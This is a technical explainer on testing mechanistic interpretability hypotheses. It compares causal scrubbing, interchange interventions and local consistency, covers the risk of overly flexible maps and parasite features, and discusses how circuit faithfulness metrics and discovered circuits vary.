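Causal scrubbing never checks whether the interpretation graph I gives the same answers as the network, because it uses I only to choose swaps. This is partly why a model that returned the first of two bits could pass under the hypothesis that it returned the second. *Causal abstraction*, which Atticus Geiger and his collaborators have applied to neural networks since 2020, avoids this problem by running the explanation as well as the network.

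### Making the same change in the network and the explanation

Suppose a researcher changes an activation in the network and translates the result into the terms of the explanation. Translating the change first, and then making it in the explanation, should lead to the same result. As an equation,

$$\tau\big(G_i(x)\big) = I_{\tau(i)}(x)$$

Here i is an *intervention*, which fixes some nodes of the model graph G at chosen values, and G_i(x) lists all the activations when G runs on the input x with those nodes fixed. The map τ translates the activations of important nodes into values of their counterparts in I. In a causal abstraction, the equation holds for every input and every intervention. The outputs of the two graphs must match without translation. Otherwise, a researcher could translate every output into the same value and wouldn't have to explain anything.

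Nobody can try every intervention on a real network, and writing down τ would take a lot of work. Researchers therefore use *interchange interventions*:

1. Choose one or more nodes of G, a base input, and a source input for each chosen node.
2. Fix each chosen node at its activation on its source input, and run the rest of G on the base input.
3. Do the same in I, with the same inputs.
4. Compare the two outputs.

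The source input determines the new value in both graphs, so the researcher doesn't need τ. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of runs in which the outputs match.

In the example where D checks whether z₁ or z₂ is greater than 3, an interchange intervention could use (2, 3, 9) as the base input and (8, 0, 4) as the source input for A. If the hypothesis is right, A changes from false to true, and so does D. The same happens to A′ and D′ in the explanation, so the outputs match. Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because A′ has different values on the two inputs. It makes only changes that should have no effect, whereas interchange interventions also test whether other changes have the effects the explanation predicts.

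*Causal Abstraction* uses this theory as a common language for causal scrubbing, path patching, causal tracing and many other methods. It argues that neural networks suit the theory unusually well because researchers can measure and set every activation exactly, which nobody can do with brains or the weather.

### Explanations on which the tests disagree

Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in an online comparison of these methods, describe a kind of explanation that always passes causal scrubbing, in which every node of I stores everything it receives. Suppose a network adds two digits, and every node of I stores the pair of digits. On the input (3, 5), the network outputs 8 and the explanation outputs (3, 5). Causal scrubbing can replace this input only with an identical one, so the network's output doesn't change and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. With interchange interventions,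 the accuracy is 0% because the explanation's output never matches the network's.

This explanation is harder to reject if the middle node of I still stores the pair but the output node adds the two digits. The outputs of I and the network then match after every interchange intervention. The explanation still isn't a causal abstraction, because the network's middle node has the activation 8 for both (3, 5) and (4, 4), and no map can translate 8 into both pairs. Interchange interventions don't detect this because they compare only the final outputs.

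Causal scrubbing can also be the stricter test. Jenner and colleagues argue that treeification, which gives every path its own input, can produce combinations of activations that swaps in the original graph can't. A small artificial network illustrates this. Each input is two random bits, p and q, and the right answer is p.

- B copies both bits from the input.
- C copies p from B. It also computes d, which is B's copy of q minus the q that C receives directly from the input.
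- D outputs 1 if B and C both report that p is 1, and 0 otherwise. However, if B's copy of q minus d is anything other than 0 or 1, D gives the opposite answer.

In an ordinary run, d is 0, so the network is always correct. The researcher proposes that B and C both carry the value of p, that D checks whether both values are 1, and that neither q nor the direct connection from the input to C matters.

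This hypothesis passes every simple interchange intervention. If B's activation comes from a source input, d becomes the source's q minus the base's q. Subtracting d from B's copy of q then gives the base's q, which is 0 or 1. If C's activation comes from a source input, d is 0, and D again gives the predicted answer.

In the treeified model, D and C have separate copies of B. The bit is q₁ in the copy of B that feeds D, q₂ in the copy that feeds C, and q₃ in the input that C receives directly. D fails if q₁ − (q₂ − q₃) is −1 or 2, which happens when (q₁, q₂, q₃) is (0, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 1). These are two of eight equally likely combinations, so the scrubbed model gets 25% of its answers wrong.

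Simple interchange interventions can't create this mismatch, because C and D always receive the same activation from B. *Causal Abstraction* also defines *recursive* interchange interventions, in which a source activation may come from a run that already contains a swap. These expose the problem, because the researcher can run C with mismatched bits, store C's activation and insert it into another run.

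The hypothesis fails only on combinations that no real input produces, so it is debatable whether it should be rejected. Jenner and colleagues think the benefits of this extra strictness are poorly understood. In the discussion of their post, a researcher familiar with causal scrubbing saw treeification mainly as a way to state more precise hypotheses, for example, that a head matters to one later head but not to others.

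A different weakness of early interchange tests was that they replaced only one node at a time. In an example by Jenner and colleagues, five nodes each check whether a number is between 5 and 10, and the network outputs the majority result. Under a false explanation, two of the nodes check only whether the number is at least 5, two others check only whether it is at most 10, and the output is true if at least four nodes are true. Replacing a single node never reveals the mistake, but replacing two nodes together can. Suppose the input is 7, and the two nodes that supposedly check for "at least 5" are given their activations from the input 1. Three nodes are still true, so the network outputs "true" while the explanation predicts "false". Causal scrubbing also rejects this explanation. On the inputs 1, 7 and 18, it lowers the share of "true" outputs from 33% to 23%.

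### Checking every step

Jenner had earlier proposed a test that compares the network and the explanation one step at a time. An explanation is a *locally consistent abstraction* if every important node satisfies

$$\tau\big(f_G(v)\big) = f_I\big(\tau(v)\big)$$

Here v lists the activations of the node's parents, f_G is the computation at the node in G, and f_I is the computation at its counterpart in I. An algorithm learns the map τ from data, and the explanation passes if any map works. The explanation that stores both digits fails at the middle node, because no map can turn 8 into the right pair of digits.

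The table compares the three practical tests on the examples above and on two more that Jenner and colleagues discuss.

| Explanation | Causal scrubbing | Simple interchange interventions | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every node stores all that it receives | passes | fails | fails |
| Invented steps lead to an output that is always the same | passes | passes | fails |
| The network averages two identical mechanisms, and the explanation mentions only one | fails | fails | often passes |
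| The explanation leaves out the bit q in the artificial network | fails | passes | passes |

Local tests also treat small errors differently from tests that compare only final outputs. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, with 64-bit numbers, and the explanation is the same simulation with 32-bit numbers. Each step is almost exactly right, so the local error is small. But the rounding errors grow until the two simulations give unrelated results, so the explanation fails any test that compares only the final outputs of a long run.

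Local tests and single interchange runs take time proportional to the size of the graph, whereas a causal scrubbing run can take exponential time. Learning the translation takes additional time, and in the worst case it is as hard as breaking a code. Jenner and colleagues suggest a faster version of causal scrubbing that follows only a small random part of the tree, but they don't know how much of the full version's strictness it would keep.

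Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, use maps in both directions. An *abstraction* map turns activations into features that people can interpret, and a *concretization* map turns features back into activations. The researcher divides the network and the explanation into the same number of steps, then checks four conditions:

1. Running the network up to any step and translating the result gives the same features as running the explanation up to that step.
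2. The same is true of each step on its own, when the explanation starts from the network's translated activations.
3. Replacing all the network's steps up to any point with the explanation's steps leaves the output unchanged.
4. Replacing any single step leaves the output unchanged.

Each condition may fail on a small share of inputs, ε, which the researcher estimates from test data. Errors can accumulate across steps, so checking each step separately isn't enough. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, and no two steps are wrong on the same input, the complete explanation could be wrong on 40% of inputs.

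Palumbo and colleagues applied the conditions to the modular-addition network and to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and five variables can be true. In their explanation, the transformer first reads the formula clause by clause and then tries different assignments of "true" and "false" to the variables. They present evidence that both explanations meet the conditions. The earlier study of modular addition had tested single steps but not the accumulated error.

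One objection to causal scrubbing and interchange accuracy is that they don't directly compare the intermediate steps of an explanation with those of the network. A test can make this comparison by using a map to translate the network's activations into the explanation's values. If the test restricts which maps are allowed, it can distinguish explanations that causal scrubbing can't. For example, causal scrubbing couldn't reject the hypothesis that a node stores a digit x when it really stores 1/x. An unrestricted map also allows this false claim, since it can translate 1/x into x. But if the researcher allows only maps of the form a + bv, where v is the activation, the map has to be 3 − 2v to give the right result for the digits 1 and 2. It then gives 2⅓ for the digit 3, so the false claim fails. The same restriction would also reject a true claim about a feature that the network stores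 in a nonlinear way.

### How flexible the translation may be

The choice of maps matters a lot in practice, because features often lie along directions that involve many neurons. Researchers therefore use *distributed* interchange interventions, in which they express the activation in new coordinates, swap some of the coordinates and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search learns the coordinates by gradient descent, so that the swaps have the effects that the explanation predicts. In its original version, the new coordinates can only be a rotation of the old ones.

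Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without a restriction on the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task. The proof makes some further assumptions, chiefly that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has an activation that can produce it. A sufficiently flexible map can then recover the input from the activation, compute the output the algorithm would give, and produce an activation that leads to that output.

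In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, flexible maps matched networks to an algorithm even when the networks couldn't solve the task. The experiments used the Pythia language models, sentences like the one about Mary and John, and a simple algorithm that records the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, the accuracy was 100% even for models with random weights. A Pythia model with 410 million weights began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model.

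A finding about where a network stores information can also depend on how flexible the maps are. In a small network that compares two pairs of vectors, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggested that the relevant information was harder to manipulate there. The difference disappeared when nonlinear maps were used.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it works on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting. But they measured accuracy on held-out data in their experiments, so testing on new examples didn't prevent the problem.

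One reply is to keep the restriction to linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) finds the restriction plausible because later parts of a network can easily use information that is available in linear form. It acknowledges that some small recurrent networks store sequences nonlinearly, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model nonlinearly storing a variable that affects its behaviour. Sutter and colleagues, by contrast, cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly.

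Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also mislead. They imagine a language model that chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. They then imagine adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A linear map can still make gender seem to control the verb.

To see how, suppose the gender neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and a second neuron, which controls the verb, is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The map uses the sum of the two neurons as one coordinate and their difference as the other. Replacing the sum while keeping the difference gives:

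| Sentence | Gender neuron | Number neuron | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −3 | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| The first sentence with the sum from the second | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The number neuron is now positive, so the model continues the sentence about the man with "are". The swap seems to confirm that feminine subjects take plural verbs in this model, although the original model uses "is" for both sentences. Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*, which combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. Using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, they also found parasite features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks.

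Causal scrubbing can expose the false claim in this toy case. If only the sum matters, the difference can come from a random sentence. But combining the sum for "woman" with the difference for "man" sets the number neuron to 2, and the model wrongly uses "are". With equal numbers of both sentences, this happens in a quarter of the runs. A researcher who also kept the difference fixed would see no errors.

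Makelov and colleagues had already described similar cases, in which swaps work through normally inactive directions. Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions isn't necessarily a problem. *Parasite Features* responds that, in its examples, the model normally uses the direction that changes the output, and the two directions concern different concepts. It concedes that it is hard to define when two directions are independent.

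Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, question what counts as an intervention. Suppose that in a causal model A causes B, so intervening on B should leave A unchanged. If someone sets B to 5 and A changes, a defender of the model can reply that the person must also have intervened on A. If only actions that leave A unchanged count as interventions on B, the prediction can never fail. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this seemingly natural definition, every causal model that fits the observational data is valid. They also prove that no definition can both avoid this circularity and meet four intuitive requirements, so they examine definitions that give up some of the requirements.

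Interchange interventions on fixed nodes largely avoid this circularity, because the node and the source input determine the change before anyone sees its effect. The problem returns when an algorithm learns the map, because training selects the map that makes the predictions correct. Causal scrubbing doesn't learn a map, but researchers have a similar freedom if they rewrite the model graph until a hypothesis passes.

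### Tests of whether a circuit is sufficient

Many studies avoid these problems by making a weaker claim. They ablate everything outside a circuit to test whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, but they don't test what any of its parts compute. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with four tasks and five models, separates the two questions. One track evaluates methods for finding circuits, and the other evaluates methods for locating specific variables in a model.

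Even the weaker claim is hard to score. In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in the following choices, among others:

- whether they ablated nodes, edges or paths
- which replacement activations they used
- whether they treated token positions separately
- whether they removed the original information from an intact run or restored it in a corrupted one.

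The paper then retested the circuit for the task with Mary and John. Ablating edges at specific token positions, which fits the circuit's definition best, gave a median score well above 100%. The original score, from ablating whole nodes, was 87%. Resampling activations gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%. The score also depended on the order of the names in the sentence and on how many prompts were averaged.

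Even the way the results are averaged can change the score. Suppose the model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points on one prompt and by 0.1 on another, and the circuit does so by 3 and by 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gives 538%, because the model's margin on the second prompt is so small. On real prompts, a few individual percentages reached the tens of thousands. The paper recommends looking at the worst cases as well as the average.

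These choices can also change which circuit is correct. The paper examined a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact. Three search algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on this model because researchers had judged their results against the circuit that zero ablation requires. All three found the correct circuit without error once researchers used the same kind of ablation to run the search and to define the correct answer.

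### Several circuits for one behaviour

The same method can find different circuits for the same task. Chen and colleagues, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small that shared only 96 edges. They then searched 20 times, each time penalising edges that earlier circuits had used. The circuits had 929 edges on average and chose the right name 99.6% of the time. Together they used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 appeared in all 20. Without the penalty, different random starting points gave a similar result, with 20 shared edges out of 6,560.

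Small choices affected other search methods too. ACDC tests the heads in each layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues changed the order, ACDC found different circuits. Edge attribution patching also found different circuits when they changed only the names in the prompts.

Chen and colleagues also looked for a core that the model needed. Three edges, from the input through the first MLP layer and one late attention head to the output, were enough to choose the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. A search that excluded all three edges failed on the whole task but succeeded when they split the prompts by the order of the names.

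Their explanation is that if each edge adds a small contribution to the output, and the number of possible sets of edges is extremely large, many different sets will have nearly the same total. The model makes the same choice with any of these sets, provided the right name normally scores well above the alternatives.

Chen and colleagues conclude that these alternatives are all active in the normal model, and aren't just backups that take over after damage. Their evidence for this is weaker than for the circuits being sufficient. Most of the tests set every connection outside the circuit to zero, so they measure what a circuit can do alone rather than what it contributes in the full network. When the researchers removed one of the first two circuits, the remaining network still contained 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges, but it chose the right name only 46% of the time, perhaps because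 it lacked the 96 shared edges or because the other connections interfered.

How much the circuits overlapped also depended on the test. With zero ablation, the ACDC runs shared 4% of all the edges they used. They shared 29% when the replacement activations came from other prompts. With a search method called edge pruning, the smallest overlap between two circuits was 6% when they only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to reproduce the model's full output distribution. So the circuits varied partly because of the choice of ablation and partly because some only had to choose the right name, but they still differed under every one of these tests.
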